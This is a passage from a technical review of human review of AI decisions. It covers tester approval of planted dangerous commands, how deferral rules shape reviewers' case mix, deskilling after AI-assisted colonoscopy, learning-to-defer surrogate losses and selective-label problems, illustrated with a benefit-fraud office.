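Planting dangerous requests gives a better measure. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 percent of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This fits the idea that approval becomes a habit, although testers who clicked through quickly may also have reached more requests.

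The company published these results while making an automated check the default, so it had an interest in human review looking poor. The testers had none of their own work at risk, so the 13.6 percent figure is weak evidence of how an engineer would treat a command aimed at their own company's database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

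The study also gives a rough measure of what a second check would add. The testers caught 6 of the 116 planted commands that the automated check missed, or 5 percent, compared with 15 percent of the commands it blocked. The testers' errors were therefore correlated with those of the automated check, even though the testers never saw its verdict.

### The mix of deferred cases

A deferral rule determines which cases reviewers see and can send them mostly one kind. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. The rarer class made up 3.2 percent of the training images. When the methods deferred about 10 percent of all images, they deferred between 38 and 48 percent of the rarer class. In a test on tweets, making one class rare in training raised its share of the deferred cases from about half to about 90 percent under all three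 methods.

Sending a reviewer a disproportionate share of a rare class can be sensible, because a machine trained on few examples of that class is more likely to get them wrong. At the benefit office, frauds are 2 percent of all claims but 4 percent of those in the deferral band. This causes problems if the reviewer's error rates depend on the proportion of frauds among the claims they review.

Pesenti and colleagues had 226 people sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. One group saw equal numbers of each, a second saw 90 percent smooth galaxies, and a third saw 90 percent non-smooth. Nobody received feedback. People correctly identified 72 percent of smooth galaxies when the mix was even, but only 62 percent when most galaxies were smooth. They did about as poorly on non-smooth galaxies when most were non-smooth. Overall accuracy was 75 percent with the even mix and about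 65 percent with the uneven ones.

Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected a more even mix and became suspicious of long runs of the same answer, as students do in multiple-choice exams. In the uneven groups, people who changed their answer after a long run were more often wrong. That evidence is weak because the same pattern could appear if people judged every image separately. Long runs in an uneven set are mostly of the common answer, and switching away from it is usually a mistake. The participants had also seen six examples of each kind beforehand, which may have suggested an even split.

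Research on visual search has found the opposite problem. Pesenti and colleagues cite laboratory experiments, tests of trained airport screeners and a study of breast cancer screening in which people missed more targets when targets were rare, typically no more than 10 percent of cases. Searchers also gave up sooner when no target was present. Two differences between the tasks could each explain why the errors went in opposite directions. Screeners know that weapons are rare, whereas the galaxy participants didn't know how common each category was. Screeners also have to find weapons in a cluttered image, whereas the galaxy participants had to put an obvious object into one of two categories.

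The office could therefore face more errors of either kind. If reviewers assumed that about half of the deferred claims were fraudulent, they would stop too many of the 825 valid ones. Each percentage point added to their false-positive rate would cost the office and claimants about 13,200 euros a month. Telling reviewers that 96 percent of these claims are valid might correct that assumption, but it might also make them miss more of the 35 frauds. The office would have to measure both error rates on the mix of claims it sends them.

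### When a review improves later decisions

*Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) models an organisation in which reviews train both the reviewer and the machine. The organisation handles four cases per period, each with three stages. An AI does the work at every stage, and the organisation can review one stage of one case per period. A case succeeds only if all three results are correct after any corrections by a human specialist.

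At first, the AI at each stage is wrong 40 percent of the time, and the specialist for that stage corrects 40 percent of the errors they review. Each review has a 25 percent chance of raising the specialist's correction rate, first to 65 and then to 90 percent. Each corrected error has an 80 percent chance of lowering the AI's error rate, first to 25 and then to 10 percent.

A review costs one twelfth as much as a successful case is worth, or 0.083. The first review has a 16 percent chance of correcting an error, and the other two stages are both right 36 percent of the time, so it produces an average of only 0.058 extra successes. An organisation that counted only the current period would therefore never review anything, and nothing would improve. It would complete about 17.3 cases over 30 periods by Heydari's formula, with each later period discounted by 3 percent. The best policy completes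 the equivalent of 29.2, net of the cost of reviews.

The best policy responds to what people and machines have actually learned. A schedule fixed in advance completes at most 26.6 cases. A simple rule does almost exactly as well as the best policy: review the stage with the least accurate AI, choose the more capable specialist in a tie, and generally stop reviewing once every AI has reached its best level.

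Heydari chose all these probabilities for illustration, and the organisation in the model always knows how capable everyone is. A benefit office often doesn't find out whether a correction was right, which would make it hard to train the AI. The advantage over the fixed schedule also nearly disappears if corrections don't improve the AI. People in the model never forget, so the model can't be used to estimate what an institution loses when its reviewers stop practising.

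### Colonoscopy after exposure to AI

Doctors use colonoscopy to find and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to point out possible growths. The centres then used the AI only on some days. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4 percent in the three months after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

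In examinations with AI, the rate was 25.3 percent. Someone who compared only the days with AI and the days without it would conclude that AI had raised detection by about three points, although both rates were below the original 28.4 percent. Heydari warns about this kind of comparison. If performance with AI falls from 90 to 85 while performance without it falls from 80 to 70, the apparent benefit of AI grows from 10 to 15 points even though both have got worse.

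However, the low rate with AI also casts doubt on whether lost skill is the whole explanation. Doctors who had merely come to depend on the AI should have done about as well with it as they had before it was introduced. Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, so the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 over periods of similar length. Budzyń and colleagues found that the fall remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why 37 percent of the patients had been referred. A different group of patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence that AI had reduced clinicians' skills.

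*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent. Neither change was statistically significant, but the result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall of about five percentage points.

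The two studies may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Heydari distinguishes reduced effort, where people could still find errors but have stopped looking carefully, from lost skill. Reduced effort on days without AI could explain the Polish result, and it could disappear once the AI was gone altogether, as in Norway. Rewards or clearer responsibility might restore effort, but recovering a lost skill requires practice.

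Beginners may respond differently because they are still learning the skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI later performed better, though the study included only six doctors. Heydari describes a field experiment in which school students did better while they had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, but did worse than a control group after losing access to it. A tutoring version with guidance from teachers largely prevented this later disadvantage.

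The benefit office could keep reviewers in practice by sending them some claims that the machine could have settled. If lack of practice raised their miss rate by ten points on the 35 frauds deferred each month, the office would lose 7,000 euros a month, enough to pay for 350 reviews. But easy claims might not preserve the skill that matters. Heydari shows that two people who are each right 68 percent of the time can add different amounts to the same AI's performance, because one may succeed on the cases the AI gets wrong. The office could give some reviewers extra practice on past frauds that the machine missed, then use planted claims to test whether they catch more than their colleagues.

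## Learning from data when to defer

An office can use planted claims to find out which reviewers catch the machine's mistakes. If it also records the reviewer's decision and the truth about each past claim, a learning algorithm can use those records to find the kinds of claim on which the reviewer does better than the machine. The algorithm can then produce a rule for deferring those claims to the reviewer, and it can train the machine to concentrate on the claims that the reviewer handles badly.

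### One loss for the machine and the reviewer

Madras and colleagues proposed training two functions on such a record. A predictor gives the machine's answer to each case, and a deferral rule chooses whether that answer or the reviewer's takes effect. The loss on a past case is:

if the machine decides: the machine's error

if the machine defers: the reviewer's error + fee

The fee is the review cost, measured in errors. A fee of 0.2 means five reviews count as much as one error. Madras and colleagues proved that if the reviewer's loss were the same on every case, learning to defer would reduce to the older problem of rejecting cases at a fixed cost.

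The experiments used records of about 11,000 criminal defendants to predict who would reoffend, with a second program playing the judge. In one test, about 30 percent of the simulated judge's answers on younger defendants were reversed, which made it less accurate overall than the machine. The deferral rule learned to send the simulated judge older defendants more often than younger ones, and the best combinations of the two were more accurate than either alone.

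Madras and colleagues gave the simulated judge an advantage by giving it data on whether the defendant later committed a violent offence. That is part of the outcome the machine had to predict, and no real judge could know it. The test therefore shows that the method can find a reviewer's strengths, but it doesn't measure how much a court would gain from using the method.

### The best rule when all errors cost the same

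Suppose each case belongs to one of several classes and every wrong answer costs 1. Answering then has an expected loss of 1 minus the highest class probability, and deferring has one of 1 minus the reviewer's chance of being right on that case, plus the fee. Deferring is therefore at least as good when:

reviewer's chance of being right − fee ≥ machine's highest class probability

With a reviewer who never errs, this is Chow's rule.

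For example, suppose a case has three possible classes with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reviewer is right on such cases with probability 0.75. If reviews are free, the machine should defer, because it would be wrong 40 percent of the time and the reviewer only 25 percent. With a fee of 0.2 per review, the value of deferring falls from 0.75 to 0.55, which is below the machine's 0.6, so the machine should answer.

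Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so the algorithm has to learn from individual cases in which each party was right or wrong. Training usually changes a model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss. An error count gives no such direction, because most small changes reverse no decision and leave the count the same, while an occasional one makes it jump. Programmers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the error count.

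### Building a surrogate loss

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, built a surrogate by treating deferral as one more class:

1. Add "defer" to the list of classes, so that in the example the model scores four options.
2. Turn the scores into positive shares that add up to 1.
3. For each past case, mark the true class as a right answer. If the reviewer was right, mark "defer" as a right answer too.
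4. Penalise the model for giving small shares to the marked options.

The penalty is:

loss = −log(share of true class) − [1 if the reviewer was right, otherwise 0] × log(share of "defer")

Across many cases like the example, the three classes are correct 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time, and "defer" earns a mark 75 percent of the time. The average loss is smallest when each option's share is proportional to how often it earns a mark. These frequencies sum to 1.75, so the share of "defer" approaches 0.75/1.75, or 0.43. That is the largest of the four shares, so the model defers.

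Mozannar and Sontag also give a more general version that can include a fee for deferring. It weights each option by the difference between its cost and the highest cost of any option on the same case. With a fee of 0.2, when the reviewer is right, the true class gets a weight of 1, deferring gets 0.8 and each wrong class gets 0. When the reviewer is wrong, deferring has the highest cost, 1.2, so it gets a weight of 0, the true class gets 1.2 and each wrong class gets 0.2.

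| Option | Average weight, no fee | Share, no fee | Average weight, fee of 0.2 | Share, fee of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Second class | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Third class | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Defer | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.34 |

With the fee, the first class has the largest share and the model answers, as the best rule requires.

The general version also handles errors with different costs, so the benefit office could use it to choose between paying, stopping and deferring a claim. If a claim has a 5 percent probability of fraud, the expected cost is 100 euros for paying it, 95 for stopping it and 51 for deferring it. With training, the shares for these three options would tend toward 28, 30 and 42 percent.

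*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that measures every cost from one fixed maximum. At the office that maximum is 2,020 euros, the cost of a review that misses a fraud. The shares would then be 33.0, 33.1 and 33.9 percent. The order is still right, but a small error in training could reverse it, even though deferring costs about half as much as either alternative. Two surrogates with the same best solution can therefore need very different amounts of data to reach it.

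### What consistency guarantees

A surrogate loss is consistent if minimizing it over all possible models also produces the best decisions. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate is consistent and that the loss from Madras and colleagues, when extended to multiple classes, is not.

Training with the extended loss can favour the wrong decision-maker. For example, suppose two classes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reviewer is right half the time. The machine should decide, because it would be wrong 40 percent of the time and the reviewer 50 percent. But the extended loss scores the machine by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true class, which averages 0.67 here, and scores the reviewer by the error rate of 0.5, so training would favour the reviewer.

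Mozannar and Sontag saw the opposite failure when they tried the extended loss on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They simulated a reviewer who was perfect on some classes and guessed on the rest. The model learned never to defer, because its own loss on the training photographs fell towards zero while the reviewer's stayed the same.

#### Limited models

Real models can represent only some of the possible rules, and consistency doesn't guarantee that a method will find the best of them. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied linear models, which separate cases with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. They constructed problems in which one line separated the cases to defer from the rest, and another classified the rest without error. The earlier methods they tested, including Mozannar and Sontag's, failed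 to find even a nearly perfect pair of lines.

One reason is that Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate penalises the machine for not knowing the answer to a case it defers. Suppose the reviewer is right and the model gives "defer" a share of 0.90 and the true class 0.05. Deferring is a perfect decision, but the loss is 3.1. It would fall to 1.4 if the model split its shares evenly between the two. A linear model then uses its limited capacity on cases that the reviewer would have got right anyway. Mozannar and colleagues replaced the two penalties with one:

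loss = −2 × log(share of true class + [1 if the reviewer was right, otherwise 0] × share of "defer")

The loss in the example is now 0.1, and it would be zero for any split between the two right options. Mozannar and colleagues proved that minimising this loss finds a perfect pair if one exists within the model's limits, a property called realizable consistency.

Finding the minimum can be hard. Mozannar and colleagues also proved that, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no efficient algorithm can always find a linear pair that beats a coin toss by any fixed margin, even when a perfect linear pair exists. Training can get stuck in false minima of their new loss, although it reached zero training error in their tests on perfectly separable data.

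They also tried a noisier problem with 1,000 cases, where the best achievable error rate was 7.5 percent. The new loss had an error rate of 17.8 percent, compared with 21.4 percent for the best earlier method. An exact search for the linear pair with the fewest training errors reached 11.2 percent, but such searches become too slow on large datasets.

#### Later guarantees

Mozannar and colleagues could not determine whether their loss was also consistent in the original sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is if the cost of deferring is just the reviewer's error. The proof does not extend to general costs, such as an error plus a fee, but they constructed a related loss that has both properties for those costs. It uses 1 minus the share instead of the logarithm.

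They also bounded how much worse the decisions can be than the best ones when training stops early. For the logarithmic loss and an unrestricted model, the excess error rate is at most the square root of twice the excess surrogate loss. If training ends within 0.005 of the lowest possible loss, the error rate is therefore within 10 percentage points of the best. Guaranteeing one percentage point would require training to within 0.00005. The bound covers the worst case and actual results may be much better, but an office could not use it to certify a deferral rule.

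Stronger guarantees made little difference to accuracy in Mao and colleagues' own tests, which compared six surrogates on three datasets with recorded human answers. In predicting reoffending, all six were between 66.0 and 66.8 percent accurate. The test set had only about 200 people, so the best and worst surrogates differed by fewer than two correct predictions.

The surrogates differed much more in how often they deferred than in accuracy. On tweets that might contain hate speech, the machine decided 45 percent of cases under Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate, with an accuracy of 91.6 percent, and 59 percent under another surrogate from 2022, with an accuracy of 92.2 percent. The first would therefore require about 140 more reviews for every 1,000 tweets. Mao and colleagues set the fee at zero, so nothing in training discouraged the extra reviews. But for an institution that pays its reviewers,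 the difference in the number of reviews would matter more than the difference in accuracy.

### Estimating the reviewer's accuracy

The office might also want to know how likely the reviewer is to be right on a claim. In the three-class example without a fee, it could calculate this by dividing the "defer" share, 0.43, by the remaining 0.57, which gives 0.75. But Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate doesn't keep the "defer" share below a half. If an imperfectly trained model gave "defer" a share of 0.6, the same calculation would give the reviewer a 150 percent chance of being right.

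Verma and Nalisnick identified this fault in 2022. Their alternative is the other surrogate in the hate-speech comparison. It makes a separate yes-or-no estimate for each class and for whether the reviewer will be right, so each estimate lies between 0 and 1. Their loss is consistent, but Mozannar and colleagues showed that it lacks realizable consistency.

A rule that only has to pick the largest share can work even when the estimate is badly calibrated. Calibration matters when circumstances change. If the fee doubles, an office with calibrated probabilities can subtract the new fee and apply the best rule at once, but an office with only the shares may have to retrain the model.

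*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) separates the estimates completely. Its surrogate adds one error term for the class probabilities and one for each reviewer's reliability, and each term is smallest when its estimate is exactly right. Its square-root bound, like the one from Mao and colleagues, guarantees little when training stops well short of the minimum.

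### Training together or in two stages

An office can train the machine and the deferral rule together, or it can keep a finished machine and learn only when to defer. A simple version of the second approach is to train the machine on every case, train another model to predict when the reviewer will be right, and defer when the reviewer seems more likely to be right than the machine. With enough data and flexible models, this also leads to the best rule.

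Training a model together with its deferral rule can help when the model's capacity is limited. Suppose a simple model could learn to judge pension claims or housing claims well, but not both, and the reviewer is excellent on housing. The model would be mediocre on both if trained alone, but training it with the deferral rule could let it specialise in pensions and leave housing to the reviewer.

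Mozannar and Sontag simulated 200 problems of this kind with linear models. Joint training raised accuracy by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the two-stage method, but only when they changed the surrogate to ignore the true class on cases the reviewer got right. Their standard surrogate only matched the two-stage method. Joint training also made better use of scarce data. With 2,000 training photographs from CIFAR-10, the jointly trained system was right on 70.1 percent of cases, compared with 62.3 percent for the two-stage method. On hate speech, with far more data per class, the two methods were within about half a point of each other.

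Specialisation has a drawback that these accuracy figures don't show. Mozannar and colleagues note that a machine trained to complement a reviewer may make many errors on the cases it defers. If the housing reviewer falls ill or has a long queue, the office can't let the machine take over those cases. Mozannar and colleagues suggest adding a second term to the loss that penalises the machine's errors on all cases, including deferred ones. This makes the machine less specialised but usable as a fallback.

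Two-stage training avoids this problem because the machine first learns to handle every case. It is also the only choice for an office that buys its machine from a vendor and can't retrain it.

Neither approach ensures that the combined system treats groups equally. In the hate-speech test, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 22.6 percentage points for the machine alone and 3 for a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet. When the two-stage method combined them, the gap rose to 44.9 points, and joint training did not reduce it significantly. Auditing the machine and the reviewer separately would not have revealed the increase.

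Madras and colleagues added a penalty to the whole system's loss for gaps in error rates between groups. In their simulations with a strongly biased judge, the rule deferred at different rates for the two groups to offset the judge's bias. That may reduce the gap in error rates, but it also means that a defendant's group affects whether a person looks at the case, which some institutions could not accept.

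### Several reviewers

With several reviewers, the model needs one "defer" option for each. The best rule is to subtract each reviewer's fee from their chance of being right, and defer to the reviewer with the highest result if it exceeds the model's highest class probability.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) constructed surrogates for this problem, both for training everything together and for learning the deferral rule alone. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) describes their work as the most general known analysis of consistency in learning to defer. But some of its conditions are demanding. When there are more than two experts and the machine is already trained, the proof of realizable consistency assumes that at most one expert is right on each case. That assumption would not hold in a benefit office, where several reviewers will be right about most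 claims.

Mao and colleagues tested the first kind of surrogate with two simulated experts, each reliable on a different 30 percent of the classes. On photographs of house numbers, their method was right 96.1 percent of the time, compared with 95.9 percent for the better of two earlier methods. But it deferred 73 percent of the photographs, while the earlier method deferred 35 percent, so each extra correct answer took about 220 extra reviews. As in their 2024 tests, there was no fee for reviews, and the method might have deferred less if training had included one.

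These methods learn with a fixed set of experts. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) extends the theory to cases that arrive one at a time while the available experts change, such as when people take leave.

### Buying information for the reviewer

A reviewer's accuracy also depends on what they can see. Montreuil and colleagues train a system to choose both an expert and a source of extra information, such as bank records, before it knows what the source contains. For each expert, the best rule finds the source that gives the lowest expected cost, counting both errors and fees, with buying no information as one of the options. It then picks the expert with the lowest expected cost.

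Suppose that, on one type of claim, a new reviewer errs 20 percent of the time without bank records and 5 percent with them. An experienced reviewer errs 10 percent of the time either way, and the records for each claim cost as much as 0.03 errors. The expected cost per claim, measured in errors, is 0.08 for the new reviewer with records and 0.10 for the experienced reviewer without them. The office should therefore choose the new reviewer and buy the records, but if records were unavailable, it should choose the experienced reviewer.

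Montreuil and colleagues proved that training this system can fail when the loss multiplies a surrogate for the choice of expert by one for the choice of information. In their example, the first expert costs 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second costs 0.20 either way. The system should therefore use the first expert without advice. But minimising the product with exponential losses gives the first expert a score of 0.60 and the second 0.40, where lower is better. The first expert scores worse because its score also reflects the 0.90 cost of using it with advice, which the system should never do.

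Treating every pair of expert and source as a separate option solves that problem but uses data wastefully, because an office will have bought records for only some past claims. Montreuil and colleagues instead take one expert without advice as a reference, since that expert's errors are known for every claim. They then estimate how often another expert, with or without advice, errs when the reference is right and when it is wrong. If the reference fails on 20 percent of claims, and the other option errs on 60 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest, its overall error rate is:

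0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20

When training had access to all the advice, this method had the lowest average loss on two datasets, one of them a fact-checking task, at every fee they tried. They measured the loss on the same development data they had used to choose the reference expert, so the advantage could be smaller on new cases.

### Tests with clinicians' decisions and live participants

Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) developed CoDoC, a two-stage system for medical images. It uses the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis from each past case to learn at which scores it is better to use the clinicians' decision. It doesn't require the images or access to the AI's internals, so a hospital can apply it to a commercial product.

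CoDoC was tested on mammograms from a British screening programme in which two people read each exam and a further opinion settles disagreements. Compared with that procedure, it reduced false positives by 25 percent with the same rate of missed cancers, and it cut clinicians' workload by 66 percent. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5 to 15 percent for three of five commercial AI systems, with no increase in missed cases.

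The clinicians' decisions are real, which makes this stronger evidence than a test with a simulated expert. But the clinicians made them during routine work, before CoDoC existed. If a hospital sent its readers only the exams that CoDoC deferred, the readers would see a different mix of cases and know that an AI had deferred each one. Replaying old decisions assumes that neither change would affect their accuracy.

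In an experiment with 196 participants by Hemmer and colleagues (2023), people to whom an AI delegated some cases performed better and were more satisfied with the task than people working without delegation, whether or not they knew the AI was delegating. Hemmer and colleagues attribute this to people's greater confidence in their own ability when an AI delegates to them. Part of the improvement in performance might instead reflect which cases the AI delegated.

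This result differs from the earlier finding that clinicians missed more positive cases when they learned that an AI had abstained. The AI in Hemmer and colleagues' experiment took account of what people were good at, whereas an AI that abstains only because it is uncertain may hand people the cases that are hardest for everyone. The tasks and participants also differed, so a hospital can't assume that its own readers would react as people did in either study.

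### The data a deferral rule needs

A classifier can learn from past claims and their true outcomes, but learning a deferral rule also requires a record of what the reviewer decided on each claim. Serious errors are rare, so collecting enough of these records can take years.

At the benefit office, the deferral band contains about 35 frauds a month. A year of reviews would therefore provide only about 420 frauds to learn from, even if investigators established the truth about every claim. That is enough to estimate the reviewer's overall miss rate to within about 4 percentage points. But a learned rule is useful because it can distinguish between kinds of claim. With ten equally common kinds, the office would have 42 frauds of each, and each miss rate would be uncertain by about 14 points in either direction. The office could easily mistake chance variation for a real difference in how well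 the reviewer handles each kind.

Mozannar and colleagues recommend linear models partly because reviewers' decisions are expensive to collect. Simpler models need fewer cases, but ordinary consistency gives the weakest guarantees for them.

Another way to save data is to predict the missing decisions. Mozannar and Sontag had people's answers for 5,000 photographs and none for another 50,000. They trained a model on the first group to predict when a typical person would err, then used its predictions to fill in the second. The resulting system was right 96.3 percent of the time, compared with 95.1 percent for a two-stage method and about 95.2 percent for the simulated person alone. People make fairly predictable mistakes with these photographs, such as confusing cats with similar animals. Predicting which forged payslips will fool a reviewer would probably be harder.

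An office with several reviewers can also choose whom to ask. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo and colleagues, 2025) proposes algorithms that consult only some of the experts on each training case, whereas the usual methods consult all of them. This reduces the number of expert decisions the office must pay for, but the algorithms still need the true outcomes.

The recorded decisions may also make reviewers look more accurate than they are. In the benchmark that Mozannar and colleagues assembled, the correct labels for the tweets and chest X-rays were a consensus of several people, and the "reviewer" was one of those people chosen at random, so each reviewer had helped decide what counted as correct. An earlier set of photographs gives a fairer test, because the reviewers' answers were separate from the labels.

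Even accurate records can mislead if reviewers made the decisions under conditions different from those they work under now. In the three-class example, the rule defers because the reviewer was right 75 percent of the time in the past. If a heavier workload lowered that to 55 percent, the machine, at 60 percent, would be more accurate, but the rule would keep deferring until someone updated it. The office should therefore collect decisions from reviewers who see the usual mix of deferred cases, with the usual information and time for each.

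Once a rule is in use, the office also no longer sees how reviewers would handle the claims that the machine settles, so it loses some of the data it needs to update the rule. Pooling decisions from many people, as Madras and colleagues suggest, does not help if nobody reviews those claims. The office could send reviewers a random 5 percent of them, which would cost about 9,100 euros a month. That sample would include only about eight frauds a month, so collecting 100 would take roughly a year.

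## Outcomes that are never observed

A random sample shows how reviewers would handle the claims that the machine settles, but not whether the reviewers would be right. The office can check that only if it learns the truth about each claim, and its own decisions can prevent this. A lender learns whether an applicant would repay only by making the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only by releasing them. A shop that declines a suspicious purchase never hears from the cardholder whether it was fraudulent. Researchers call these records selective labels, because they contain true outcomes only for cases that received a particular decision.

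A model trained on such records answers a different question from the one the institution is asking. As De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out, the institution wants the probability of an outcome given the recorded facts, but the model estimates:

P(outcome | recorded facts, and a person let the case through)

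Cases with observed outcomes differ from cases without them, even when their records look the same, if people rely on information that nobody wrote down. If a bank's staff approve applicants with poor credit scores only when those applicants seem unusually reliable in person, the bank's records will make applicants with poor scores look safer than they are.

A missing outcome can also be mistaken for a confirmed prediction. After a cardiac arrest, doctors who expect no recovery may withdraw life support, and the patient then dies, so no one learns whether the patient would have recovered with continued support. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) treats this as a particularly high-stakes selective-label problem, because the outcomes needed to test a prediction depend on the same judgments the model is meant to support.

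Missing outcomes are easier to recover in benefit fraud than in lending. A payslip is already either forged or genuine when the claim arrives, so an investigator can find out which without paying the claim. A lender that rejects a borrower can't find out whether they would have repaid.

### The second gap

Under deferral, the reviewer's judgment can be missing from a claim's record as well as the truth.

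| What happened to the claim | Reviewer's judgment on record | How the office would learn of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Machine paid it | No | The fraud comes to light later |
| Machine stopped it | No | The claimant appeals |
| Reviewer paid it | Yes | The fraud comes to light later |
| Reviewer stopped it | Yes | The claimant appeals |

Leitão and colleagues describe the consequences for online shops, where analysts may review only 5 percent of purchases, mostly those on which the machine is least confident. The analysts' decisions on these purchases don't reliably show how they would handle the rest. Mozannar and Sontag filled in missing human answers with a model's predictions, but Leitão and colleagues argue that this fails when the answered cases are not a random selection. A shop therefore can't simply retrain a learned deferral rule on the data the rule produces, even if the analysts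 never change.

Some recent methods learn while they defer. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the system receives the true answer to a question only if it passed that question to an expert, and only once the expert has worked through the queue. Lykouris and Weng's model of content moderation has the same restriction. Both treat the expert's answer as the truth. At the benefit office, where reviewers release 30 percent of the frauds they see, about 10 of the 35 frauds deferred each month would enter the records as valid claims.

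### How a mistake stays out of the records

Suppose that 5 percent of seasonal workers' claims are fraudulent and that reviewers catch every fraud among the claims they read. In the first year, they read a random tenth of these claims. The office records the other nine tenths as valid because nobody found anything wrong with them, so its records show a fraud rate of 0.5 percent.

The office retrains its model on those records, and the new model scores seasonal workers' claims at 0.5 percent. This is below the 1.5 percent threshold for deferring, so nobody reviews these claims in the second year. The second year's records show no fraud, which lowers the next model's estimate further. Paying one of these claims without review costs the office an expected 49 euros more than deferring it.

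A mistake in the other direction can also last. If the first model had scored the same claims at 15 percent, the office would have stopped them all without reading them. Its only evidence for correcting the score would have come from a few appeals.

Researchers who train models on hospital records sometimes count untested patients as healthy, although some of them may be ill. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) gives the example of women, whom doctors test too rarely for cardiovascular disease. A model trained on those records may recommend testing women less often than men, which would preserve the gap. The paper's method replaces each untested patient's "healthy" label with an estimate, then adjusts the estimate for how likely the patient was to be tested. The method reduced the differences between groups in simulations and in a sepsis task based on hospital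 data, but researchers can't use it to learn about patients who had no chance of being tested.

The office could leave unreviewed claims out of the training data instead. In the example, that would give the correct rate of 5 percent, but only because the reviewers read a random tenth. If they had picked the most suspicious tenth, the estimate would be too high.

### Judges who differ in leniency

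Disagreement between decision-makers can help to fill the gap. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) introduced a method called contraction, which compares an algorithm with judges who make bail decisions. It requires judges who release different shares of defendants and who receive their cases at random. With invented figures, it works like this:

1. A lenient judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 900 defendants, of whom 140 fail to return to court.
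2. The algorithm ranks those 900 by risk, and the researchers treat the riskiest 100 as jailed. The records show that 45 of these 100 failed to return, which leaves 95 failures among the other 800.
3. A stricter judge also hears 1,000 cases and releases 800 defendants, of whom 110 fail to return.

At the same release rate, the lenient judge and the algorithm together have 15 fewer failures than the strict judge. Nobody has to guess what a jailed defendant would have done, because the algorithm only removes people from the group the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known.

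The same team applied this reasoning to New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). If an algorithm and a judge release equal numbers of people, the change in the failure rate from switching to the algorithm depends on the difference between two quantities:

failure rate of those the judge jailed and the algorithm would release − failure rate of those the judge released and the algorithm would jail

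Court records contain the second quantity but not the first. The algorithm was a moderately good predictor. Given one released defendant who later failed and one who did not, it assigned the higher risk to the one who failed about 71 percent of the time.

The study estimates that the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court. These figures come from a simulation that estimated how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, based on how released defendants with similar records behaved. If judges had jailed people for good reasons that the data omit, such as gang membership, the simulation would overstate the algorithm's benefits.

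The leniency comparison is less prone to that error, but it has its own assumptions. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that judges receive cases at random and are equally good at using information missing from the records. If the lenient judge used that information better, the comparison would attribute the judge's skill to the algorithm. The comparison also tests a joint decision, since defendants go free only if both the lenient judge and the algorithm would release them. It therefore can't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even lenient judges jail.

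Judges may also have goals beyond preventing failures to appear. A defendant in jail can lose a job or a home, and a judge who gives that weight might seem careless when compared with an algorithm that ignores it. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Rambachan later analysed 758,027 New York bail decisions and found that at least 32 percent of judges made decisions that were inconsistent with maximising expected utility. Unusual priorities are therefore unlikely to explain all of the algorithm's advantage.

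#### Settling for a range

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and gives the idea a more formal basis. It treats the choice of judge as an instrumental variable, which affects whether the court observes an outcome but not what the outcome would be.

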